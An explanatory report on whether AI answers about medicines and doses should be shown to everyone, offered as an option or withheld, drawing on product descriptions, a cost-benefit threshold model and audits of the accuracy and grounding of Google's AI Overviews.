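# Should AI Answers About Medication and Dosing Be Unavoidable, Optional or Withheld by Default?

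## How AI answers about medicines reach people

AI answers about medicines are replies to questions about drugs, written by a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. They reach people in two main ways. A search engine may place an AI summary among its ordinary links, whether or not the searcher wanted one. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini answers questions that people choose to ask it.

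Most reliable information about a medicine is based on its drug label, the regulator-approved document that states the medicine's uses, doses, warnings and interactions. In the United States, a prescription drug's label can run to dozens of pages, with sections on kidney disease, pregnancy and overdose. The European Union splits this information between a long document for professionals and a leaflet in the box. The label is the closest thing to an answer key for drug questions, but it describes groups of patients, so someone still has to work out which group a person belongs to.

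Companies that build these systems have to choose a default, meaning what a person gets without changing a setting or asking for something else. For drug questions, the default can range from an AI answer that everybody sees to no AI answer at all. Current products include both extremes and several options in between.

### Three defaults

An AI answer is unavoidable if everyone sees it and no setting turns it off permanently. Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, are unavoidable in this sense. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature that users cannot turn off. Users who want plain links can select a "Web" filter only after running a search, and the filter applies only to that search. Google is revising its Search settings, so these details may change.

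"Unavoidable" means that users can't control whether a summary appears, not that one appears every time. Google tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and it sometimes removes them for individual queries. In January 2026, after The Guardian reported misleading health summaries, two searches about the normal range of liver blood tests stopped producing an overview, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026). So Google itself already chooses to withhold some health answers.

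People can switch off an optional answer for good (opt-out) or have to ask for it (opt-in). The search engine DuckDuckGo has an opt-out summary called Search Assist, which people can set to "often", "sometimes", "on-demand" or "never". The default is "sometimes". The company's founder, Weinberg, writes in *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google’s AI Overviews* that an answer usually first appears as two brief sentences, and that it moves down the page or disappears when the company thinks the ordinary results are better.

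OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as an opt-in feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT, with a waitlist, where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. The company said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) lists similar launches by competitors in those months, including Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health.

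OpenAI has since replaced the separate space by bringing connected records into ordinary chats. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), its announcement of the July release to American adults, says it did this because more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access to the space took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Users now opt in to connecting their records, and by default ChatGPT asks permission before drawing on them. Someone who connects nothing can still ask about a dose in any chat, so the opt-in affects how much information the model has about the person but not whether it answers.

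A system at the far end withholds by default, which means it gives no AI answer to a class of questions unless stated conditions are met. In 2026, the software company Oracle announced a patient portal, a website where patients see their own records. Its guardrails stop the AI from giving diagnoses, medical advice or treatment recommendations. According to the fuller text carried by the trade magazine Pipeline, the AI suggests that patients who ask for advice consult their provider, or call 911 in an emergency. Someone who asks whether to take a higher dose should therefore get a referral. The portal will still explain a patient's current medicines in plain language (HIT Consultant, 2026).

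Other hospital systems give AI a limited role. Sutter Health's Emmie, an assistant in the Californian hospital group's patient portal, answers general health questions and summarizes the patient's chart but gives no personalized medical advice. At Vanderbilt Health in Tennessee, patients can choose to use an assistant that asks a few follow-up questions, for instance about a medication, and then drafts a message to the care team for a clinician to answer.

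A product's place in the range can also change. Google introduced AI Overviews as an opt-in experiment in May 2023 and launched them to users across the United States a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). The Google and OpenAI examples suggest that an opt-in stage can be a trial period rather than a settled policy.

### From query to summary

When someone searches for "ibuprofen with lisinopril", a common painkiller and a common blood pressure drug, Google's systems first determine whether to show an AI overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), one should appear only where it adds something to ordinary results and the systems have high confidence in the quality of the response. Often none appears. Rijo cites a measurement by the analytics firm Semrush that found overviews on about 13% of results pages, a share that has since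 risen, by different amounts in different subjects. Health is among the topics Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information can do serious damage. For these topics, Google sets a higher bar for the sources behind an overview, but it can still show one about a drug. Many of these overviews include a prompt to seek expert advice.

If the query passes, the system retrieves documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Google's guide for website owners describes query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The painkiller query might likewise lead to searches on lisinopril's interactions, on ibuprofen and the kidneys, and on pain relief for people with high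 blood pressure. Google's ordinary ranking systems choose the pages from its ordinary search index.

A customized version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the summary from the retrieved pages. Finally, the system adds links to pages that are meant to support the text. Grounding refers to whether a linked page supports the statement beside it.

Errors can enter at any of these points. Retrieval may turn up a page about a different strength of the same drug, and the model may misread a correct page or leave out the condition that made the page's advice safe. Google acknowledges that its AI search features sometimes misinterpret web content or miss context, but finding out how often this happens with medicines requires audits. Even if the system read every page correctly, in the process Google describes it would still write its answer without first asking for the searcher's age,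 kidney test results or other medicines. The searcher can ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but only after the first answer has appeared.

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot has no ordinary results page to fall back on, so it normally replies to whatever a person types, either from what the model learned in training or after a web search. It can also ask for a missing fact before giving a dose. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gave to free users in 2026, is better at asking for missing facts than it was before.

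A clinician's reference tool differs from both. Specialist editors maintain it drug by drug, as with the British National Formulary, the standard British guide to prescribing. Its readers are professionals who usually have the patient's chart at hand and may notice an absurd dose. Some AI products are also made for these readers. The law firm Epstein Becker Green distinguishes ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to healthcare organizations, from the consumer product, whose terms leave the user to judge whether an answer is right. Software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care is called clinical decision support, and regulators have separate rules for it.

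### How many people see them

In May 2026, Google's chief executive said that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The Gemini chatbot app had passed 900 million by then and 1 billion by late October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

Those totals cover every subject. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health-related questions in July 2026, up from 230 million in January. Gizmodo reported in January that more than 40 million people did so every day.

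The Google and OpenAI figures measure different things. OpenAI's 300 million counts people who type a health question into ChatGPT each week, whereas Google's figure presumably includes anyone whose search triggers an AI Overview. Neither figure counts questions about medicines separately. But if only 1% of the people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week wanted to know about a dose, that would be 3 million people.

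### Six classes of drug question

Drug questions differ in how much the right answer depends on the person asking. It helps to sort them into six classes.

| Class | Everyday example | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up a label fact | "Should I take this antibiotic with food?" | The exact product, its form and strength |
| Calculating a dose | "How much liquid ibuprofen for my toddler?" | Weight, age, product strength; for many drugs, kidney or liver function |
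| Interactions | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" | Every other drug and supplement, plus existing conditions |
| Missed doses | "I forgot my pill last night. Do I take two today?" | The exact product, hours since the dose was due, how many doses the person missed |
| Changing or stopping a prescribed drug | "I feel better. Can I stop my antidepressant?" | Why the doctor prescribed it, the current dose, time on the drug, other illnesses |
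| Suspected overdose | "My son swallowed some of my iron tablets" | What, how much, what strength and when; body weight; symptoms |

The facts on a medicine's label are the same for nearly everyone with the same product, so a summary only has to copy them correctly. Calculating a dose takes more than copying, and a mix-up over product strength alone can double the dose. In the United States, children's ibuprofen liquid commonly contains 100 mg in 5 mL, while the concentrated drops for infants contain 50 mg in 1.25 mL. A 100 mg dose is therefore 5 mL of the children's liquid but 2.5 mL of the infant drops. A parent who reads "5 mL" and uses the infant drops gives 200 mg.

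Kidney function is harder, because people can't read it off a bottle or a bathroom scale. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, and labels often call for a lower dose when they work slowly. A widely used estimate, the Cockcroft–Gault formula, gives clearance in millilitres per minute:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys slow down, so it is used to estimate kidney function. For a woman who weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the estimate is about 54 mL/min at age 40 and about 32 at age 80. Some drug labels change the dose at 50, so two women with the same weight and blood result can need different doses of the same drug. A search for just the drug's name and the word "dose" doesn't include the patient's age, sex, weight or creatinine.

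Timing matters most for missed doses, and the rule can change between products that people call by the same name. British guidance counts a traditional progestogen-only contraceptive pill as missed when it is more than three hours late, but allows twelve hours for one containing desogestrel. Stopping a drug may be dangerous if it is done too quickly. Someone with heart disease who abruptly quits a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, risks worse chest pain or a heart attack. Unlike the other questions, one about a suspected overdose is best answered with a phone number for a poison centre or an ambulance. Waiting for symptoms can be a serious mistake, because a person who has taken too much paracetamol (acetaminophen) may feel fairly well for a day while the liver fails.

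The wording of a question doesn't always reveal its class. A healthy adult who asks for the "maximum dose of ibuprofen" needs a fact from the label, but someone with failing kidneys who asks the same thing needs to know whether to take the drug at all. Connected medical records could help an AI distinguish these cases, since they may include lab results and medication lists, but OpenAI warns that a list may still show a medicine the person has stopped taking.

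How much an error matters also depends on the drug. An adult who takes one extra capsule of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, will usually come to no harm. Other drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the effective dose is close to the harmful one. Standard examples are warfarin (a blood thinner), lithium (for bipolar disorder) and digoxin (for the heart). The enzymes that break down phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, reach their capacity at ordinary doses, so a small increase in dose can raise the blood level disproportionately. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and patients have died after taking it daily by mistake, an error that a summary could cause by getting one word wrong.

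These risks combine in older patients, who tend to have weaker kidneys and longer medication lists. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) tested chatbots on such cases in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* and found that the answers got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines rose.

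## Theory: what each default costs and saves

An AI answer about a medicine can help or harm the person who reads it, or make no difference. A company that sets a default has to weigh these outcomes in advance, for millions of people it knows little about. There are serious arguments for and against each default.

### The case for showing everyone an answer

Some people ask AI about their health because they can't see a healthcare provider. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a survey of more than 5,500 American adults from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past month, 16% said they did so because they couldn't get access to a provider, and 14% because they couldn't pay for a visit. Cost was a reason for 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000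 or more. Of all the recent users, 46% had asked about the side effects of medicines.

Speed matters too. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. A parent holding a bottle of ibuprofen at 2 a.m. wants to know the dose right away. Giving the answer without requiring a setting also helps parents who don't know the setting exists.

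OpenAI's policy paper *Keeping Patients First* (2026) uses figures like these to argue for wide access. It also cites a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection. Patients who had access to a chatbot and used it started PrEP at three times the rate of those who didn't. But people who choose to talk to a chatbot about PrEP are probably already more interested in taking it, so the chatbot probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

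Most of this supports making AI answers available rather than unavoidable. Someone who opens ChatGPT at 2 a.m. has already chosen to ask an AI, and an opt-in summary could serve that person too. Making the summary unavoidable adds an answer for people who would otherwise have read an ordinary page.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested what people lose without AI Overviews. American volunteers installed a browser extension that hid them from a randomly chosen group for two weeks and left them in place for another group. On searches that would normally produce an overview, hiding it raised clicks to outside sites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with Google and found information equally easy to find, and over 95% of each group noticed no change or weren't sure. However, the experiment covered desktop searches on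 every subject, and people can be satisfied with a search even if it leaves them with the wrong dose.

### The case for letting people choose

In *Invisible prescribers*, published on a website of the BMJ, a British medical journal, van Kolfschooten and Gross object that most people who search Google for health information never chose to consult an AI. These users typed a question such as "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" into a search engine, as they always had, but now an AI answers it and they can't turn this off permanently. Needs also differ. A nurse who wants a quick reminder may like a summary that a patient on twelve medicines would rather not see.

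The article's other complaint is that people used to compare health agencies, hospitals and forums, but with a summary "that step disappears". Some evidence supports this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. These data are observational, and questions that trigger overviews may be easier to answer. Agarwal and Sen used random assignment, which deals with that problem, and still found 38% fewer clicks.

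But "disappears" is too strong, because many people weren't comparing sources anyway. With the overviews hidden, 54% of the searches in that experiment still ended without a click to an outside site. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, so moving a summary further down might bring back some cross-checking without removing the answer. The placement finding isn't proof that this would work, because Google doesn't place overviews at random.

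The main weakness of offering a choice is that people often keep the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites two examples. In a study of organ donation, 82% of participants chose to donate when that was the default, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Among new employees, 86% joined a retirement plan when their employer had preselected it, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

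Later research has found smaller and less consistent effects. Columbia Business School summarizes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, in which people chose a preselected option 27% more on average. Several of the studies found no effect, and two found the reverse. Defaults worked better when people took them for a recommendation or the status quo, and people could easily take a box at the top of Google's results for both. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which the default's advantage almost disappeared when people took longer to decide. Few people stop to think about a search setting, so this probably wouldn't weaken the default much here.

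The closest evidence comes from an experiment on default search engines with 2,354 desktop users, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). When Google users were asked to choose a default, only 1.2% moved to Bing. The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of those, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy. The researchers estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive to the setting.

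They also reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants to make it worse. These participants noticed and rated the quality lower, but the researchers detected no significant change in how many kept using Bing. The data don't rule out a drop of up to nine percentage points. If people keep using a search engine after noticing that its results are worse, they are unlikely to turn off a summary because of a dosing error they can't detect.

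### The case for withholding

Some medication mistakes are irreversible. The standard example is taking methotrexate, a weekly arthritis drug, every day. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* describes an inquiry that the British health service convened in 2000 after a patient died from accidentally taking a higher dose every day. The inquiry made 28 recommendations. A study of Danish registers, cited in *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis*, identified 173 errors with the drug, nearly two thirds of which caused harm and nine of which were fatal. Safety specialists class accidental methotrexate overdose as a "never event", meaning that it should be completely preventable, but *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate* found that many pharmacists have come across patients taking the drug daily.

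Bad answers are more dangerous when readers can't spot them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site and asked four physicians to grade the answers. Lay readers who didn't know the source found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors, and were inclined to follow them. The model was an early one, and 44% of its answers fell in the low-accuracy group. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones any easier to recognize. *But it sounded confident* found that people were very skeptical of inaccurate chatbot advice in some scenarios but largely agreed with it in others.

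People still have the question when an AI withholds the answer, so withholding is safe only if what they do next is safe. Patients, doctors and pharmacists were making fatal mistakes with methotrexate long before chatbots existed. If someone has misread the label, seeing "once a week" at the top of a results page could prevent an overdose. Without it, they may open a worse page, ask a friend or guess.

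### When an answer is worth giving

A short calculation puts these arguments on one scale. Let c be the probability that an answer is right for the person asking, B the benefit if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. On average, the answer is then worth cB − (1 − c)L. Let u be the value of going without, meaning the result of whatever the person would do instead. The system should answer when

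cB − (1 − c)L > u.

Collecting the terms in c gives c(B + L) > L + u, so the system should answer when

c > (L + u) / (L + B).

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one loses 19. If going without an answer is worth nothing (u = 0), the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. For someone with a pharmacist nearby, u might be 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.975. For someone who would otherwise make a risky guess, u might be −0.5, which lowers it to 0.925.

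So people with poor alternatives should get answers at lower confidence, as the argument from access implies. But the adjustment is modest. When L = 19, changing u by a full point moves the threshold by only 0.05, whereas cutting L to 3 lowers it from 0.95 to 0.75 when u = 0. If a person's alternative is as good as a right answer (u = B), the threshold reaches 1 and the system should never answer.

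*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same trade-off for grading AI models. Most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Instead, the model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.95 the penalty is 19, as in the example above. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but the paper describes this as impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A company that sets a default for drug questions can't avoid the issue as easily, because any default implies some view of how bad a wrong answer is.

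The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way for a pattern recognition system to decline to classify an item, which is now called a reject option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which a right answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, which can vary from case to case. The system should reject when its highest probability is no more than 1 − d. The rule above is the same rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, a wrong answer loses B + L and going without an answer loses B − u. Dividing the second loss by the first gives d = (B − u)/(B + L), so 1 − d = (L + u)/(L + B).

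This reasoning depends on c being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. If a system reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, then with L = 19 and u = 0 the rule predicts an average gain of 0.40 points per answer, but the actual result is an average loss of 1 point. Researchers have to test how accurate language models' stated confidence is.

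It also matters what c refers to, because a model can be almost certain what a label says and still be wrong for the person asking. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons to abstain. One is ambiguity, where the available information doesn't settle the answer and more training data won't help. A dose question without a kidney test result is an example, because a relevant fact is missing. The other is novelty, where a case is too unlike the training data, as a question about a newly approved drug might be.

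When a fact is missing, the system can ask for it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a similar choice doctors face, both expressed as the probability that the patient has the disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the higher one, and run a test first in between. For a drug question, the test is a follow-up question. Suppose the standard dose is right for 90% of the people who ask and harmful for the 10% with weak kidneys. With the same L and u, giving everyone the standard dose loses an average of 1 point per person. A system that first asks about kidney disease, and gets accurate replies, can give the dose to the 90% and refer the rest to a pharmacist, for an average gain of 0.9 points. This is possible in a chatbot but not in Google's overview, which can't ask a follow-up question before it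 answers.

### From single questions to defaults

A default applies one decision to many questions. The table illustrates this with 10,000 searches about medicines. All of its numbers are made up, and B = 1 throughout.

| Class of question | Searches | Share of answers right | L | u | Total value with AI answers | Total value without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label facts | 7,000 | 98% | 5 | 0.3 | 6,160 | 2,100 |
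| Ordinary doses and interactions | 2,500 | 90% | 19 | 0 | −2,500 | 0 |
| High-risk drugs and suspected overdoses | 500 | 90% | 99 | −0.5 | −4,500 | −250 |

Only the label facts clear their threshold of about 0.88. Showing an answer on every search scores −840 points in total, because the 500 most dangerous searches cancel most of the gain from the 7,000 easy ones. Withholding every answer scores 1,850, and answering the label facts while withholding the rest scores 5,910.

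Making answers optional gives totals between those of the other two defaults. If the summary is on by default and 10% of people switch it off, the total is −571. If it is off by default and 20% switch it on, the total is 1,312. Both totals assume that people who change the setting ask the same mix of questions as everyone else. An opt-in would do better if it mainly attracted people with poor alternatives. Under either default, one setting covers every class of question, so someone who turns summaries on for label facts also gets them for overdoses.

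The ranking depends on the model's accuracy. If accuracy rises to 97% for ordinary doses and interactions and to 99.5% for the high-risk questions, showing an answer on every search scores 7,410 points, more than withholding by class. A company that withheld answers about interactions when its model was weak could therefore do harm by continuing to withhold them after the model improved.

Withholding by class also holds back reliable answers along with unreliable ones. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term "separated rejector" for a filter like this, which screens cases before they reach the model. It is simple, and anyone can see why a case got no answer, but it ignores the model's confidence. A dependent rejector uses the model's output, so it could release the interaction answers that clear the threshold and withhold the rest, but only if the confidence scores are reliable.

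### What the evidence has to supply

To replace the made-up numbers with real ones, researchers need the error rate, the severity of errors, the share of people who act on an answer, and what people do when they don't get one. They need a separate error rate for each class of question, because an average over all drug searches would mostly reflect easy questions.

The average severity of errors is hard to estimate because rare disasters can dominate it. An average loss of 19 points could come from 98 errors that lose 1 point each and two that lose 901 each. A study that found only 20 of these errors would probably miss both disasters, making the errors look harmless.

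If people follow right and wrong answers equally often, the share who act on an answer doesn't affect the threshold, because anyone who ignores the answer gets u whether it is right or wrong. The share then affects only how much good or harm a default does in total. The threshold falls if people follow wrong answers less often than right ones. If they follow them half as often, it falls from 0.95 to about 0.90 in the main example. The results of Shekar and colleagues suggest that lay readers are not much more likely to ignore wrong answers than right ones.

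What people do without an answer is the hardest to observe, because a search log doesn't show whether they phoned a pharmacist or guessed. Agarwal and Sen's method could help if researchers hid AI summaries at random on drug questions only, then asked people what dose they had settled on and checked it against the label.

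## Audits of live search summaries

To choose a default for drug questions, a company needs to know how often its answers are wrong. Outsiders can estimate this with an audit, in which researchers send questions to the public search engine and save the results pages. Unlike a test of the language model alone, an audit covers the whole system, including which pages Google retrieves and whether it shows a summary.

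A saved search page doesn't show who would have read it or what they would have done next. Researchers also don't have Google's search logs, so they must choose which questions to send. Both the questions and the results vary a lot between studies.

### How often summaries appear

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches on 19 topics over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. If drug searches follow the same pattern, someone who types "how much ibuprofen can I take" is much more likely to get a summary than someone who types "ibuprofen dose", although both want the same fact.

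Audits of health searches find higher rates. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, the analytics firm Ahrefs examined 146 million results pages and found overviews on 44.1% of those for medical queries, more than double the overall rate. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found overviews for 84% of 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found them for 96.4% of 3,611 health questions sent to Google.

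These figures don't form a trend, because the audits used different kinds of questions as well as different dates. Trending searches mostly reflect the news. Hu and colleagues point out that pregnancy and baby care account for only 0.05% of the episodes in an archive of Google's search trends, because people ask about them steadily all year. People probably ask about common medicines steadily too, so the 13.7% figure, which comes from trending searches, is weak evidence of how often those questions get summaries. The 96.4% figure comes from long, fully worded questions, many of them about serious problems. Google says it holds health topics to a higher standard, but it still showed summaries for nearly all of these questions.

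### Grading summaries against physicians' rubrics

The most detailed evidence on the quality of health summaries comes from Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University. They took their questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025 to evaluate chatbots. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric listing what physicians think a good answer should include or avoid.

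Each item on a rubric is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The grader decides which items an answer meets, adds up their points and divides the sum by the most points the answer could have earned.

Suppose a rubric has three desirable items worth 7, 5 and 8 points, and a warning worth −8. A summary that meets the first two items scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. If it also makes the error described in the warning, its score falls to 4 out of 20, or 20%. A summary can therefore score low by leaving things out, even if it says nothing false.

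The researchers kept the English questions about a healthcare problem and submitted them word for word between September 16 and 18, 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the 3,474 usable overviews on 41,180 rubric items. Not every rubric had every type of item, so the number of overviews varies between results.

| Measure | Overviews graded | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rubric items | 3,474 | 38.2% of available points |
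| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% of available points |
| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% of available points |
| Awareness of the person's context | 2,401 | 32.3% of available points |
| General check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% passed |
| Specific inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had named | 2,065 | 22.2% contained one |
| Appropriate referral in emergencies | 413 | 94.9% gave one |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and stated errors for only 11%, so the accuracy score of 54.2% doesn't mean that almost half of what they said was false. The completeness score, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs, also depends partly on length. The overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians wrote their rubrics for chatbot answers, which tend to be somewhat longer.

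With medicines, though, an omission can be as dangerous as a false statement. A summary that correctly gives the usual maximum dose of ibuprofen but doesn't mention kidney disease would lose points for the omission, and a reader with failing kidneys could still be hurt by following it.

The 93.4% and 22.2% figures come from different checks, which is why they seem to conflict. The first check is for any factual error in an answer, and the second is for a particular claim that physicians had warned against, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews that passed the first check, 28% still contained a claim that physicians had warned against. A grader probably finds an error more easily when given the specific claim to look for.

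The 22.2% figure applies only to questions where physicians had thought of a specific mistake to warn about. That is about 458 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. The 13% is probably too low for errors in general, since it counts an overview as correct whenever physicians hadn't named a mistake for its question. If 13% of drug summaries contained a harmful claim, the other 87% would fall well short of the 95% threshold in the earlier example, where an error did 19 times as much harm as a right answer did good, but would clear the 75% threshold for errors that did three times as much. But the study has no separate figures for drug questions, and some of the flagged claims were merely inaccurate.

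The error rate also varied by type of question. It was 13.0% for emergency questions (146 overviews) and 35.4% for a group that HealthBench calls "response depth" (161 overviews), where an oversimplified answer can leave out something the person needs to make a decision. A question about a suspected overdose resembles the first group, while a dosing question from someone with several illnesses is closer to the second. The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples are small.

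The favorable result on emergencies matters for the choice of a default because an overview that tells someone to call an ambulance could be more useful than a page of links. Nearly 95% of the 413 overviews referred people with appropriate urgency, but about 21 did not. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people would have found without the overview.

The researchers compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading on a sample of earlier answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. However, that sample covered only 34 general items that many rubrics share. About 85% of the items in the audit were specific to one question, including all those behind the 22.2% figure. GPT-4.1 may grade these just as well, but the comparison didn't include them.

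The longest questions had little effect on the overall results. The median question had 31 words, and some were whole conversations that the researchers had combined into one search. The combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.3% for the full set and 39.6% for the 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. Many of these single questions are still much longer than "ibuprofen with lisinopril", and a shorter search gives Google even less information about the person.

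Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn overviews off, or refer people to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky, which would mean withholding answers by class of question. Their results are good evidence that many overviews are incomplete and some are unsafe. But they didn't grade the ordinary search results against the same rubrics, so it isn't clear whether people would get better advice without the overviews.

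### Whether the links support the text

A reader could catch a wrong dose by following the link beside it only if the linked page covers the same point. Agnoli and colleagues tested this with HallOumi, a model that checks statements against source documents. They divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, of which 12,175 had citations they could check. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

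HallOumi judged 47.1% of the checkable statements to be supported. It turned out to be stricter than people. Human coders reviewed 100 statements and considered 67 of them supported, and HallOumi agreed on 51 of those, or 76.1%. It also agreed on 30 of the 33 that the coders considered unsupported, which means it wrongly accepted 9.1%. If the true share of supported statements is p, HallOumi should therefore report

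0.761p + 0.091(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 0.471 and solving for p gives a corrected estimate of 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, mainly because the correction depends on just 100 statements.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended. An overview could also give an unsupported dose or waiting time between tablets.

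An unsupported statement can still be true, and in this audit an overview's grounding was almost unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for those that had them. The model may write mostly from what it learned in training, or the system may find citations after it has written the answer. The cited pages may also be out of date. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. Noise in both measurements would also hide a weak relationship, and the shorter questions did show a slight correlation of 0.06.

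Overviews cited nothing for 17.6% of the questions the researchers classed as high-risk, where readers might most want citations, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. Question length seems to explain much of this gap, because the figures were 7.5% and 4.3% among short questions. Later experiments on trust help show how much the missing citations matter, since people may believe an answer more when it has links, whether or not they open them.

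Xu and colleagues found far fewer problems. They split their overviews into 98,020 small claims and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%. Their trending searches were simpler than HealthBench's medical questions, and they used a different model to check the claims. Agnoli's team also judged a whole paragraph or bullet point at a time instead of small claims. For a drug question, the true rate could be anywhere between the two results.

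Better sources might not solve this, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to how accurately overviews reported them. Even if Google drew only on official drug labels, its model could still leave out a condition or attach a dose to the wrong strength.

The audits disagree about the quality of the sources that overviews cite. In the Northwestern study, overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 4.7% of the overviews' citations and 8.0% of the ordinary results, while WebMD, a commercial health site, supplied 2.0% of the citations and 1.4% of the ordinary results. The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, though the differences were small. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, rated the sites that overviews cited as more credible than the other sites on the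 first page. Hu and colleagues looked at the most frequently cited sites and put 17% of the overviews' citations in their lowest credibility group, compared with 35% of the ordinary links.

The teams' different comparisons may be part of the explanation. Google's top five results are likely to be better than the rest of the page, and the Northwestern team left out Reddit and Quora threads because it couldn't read them properly. Someone who clicks the first link may find a slightly better source than the overview's, while someone who scrolls down to a forum may find a worse one.

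A separate analysis suggests that AI summaries can become more accurate while their links fully support them less often. For The New York Times, the startup Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches; The Star carries the Times article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Based on these figures, the share of all answers that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

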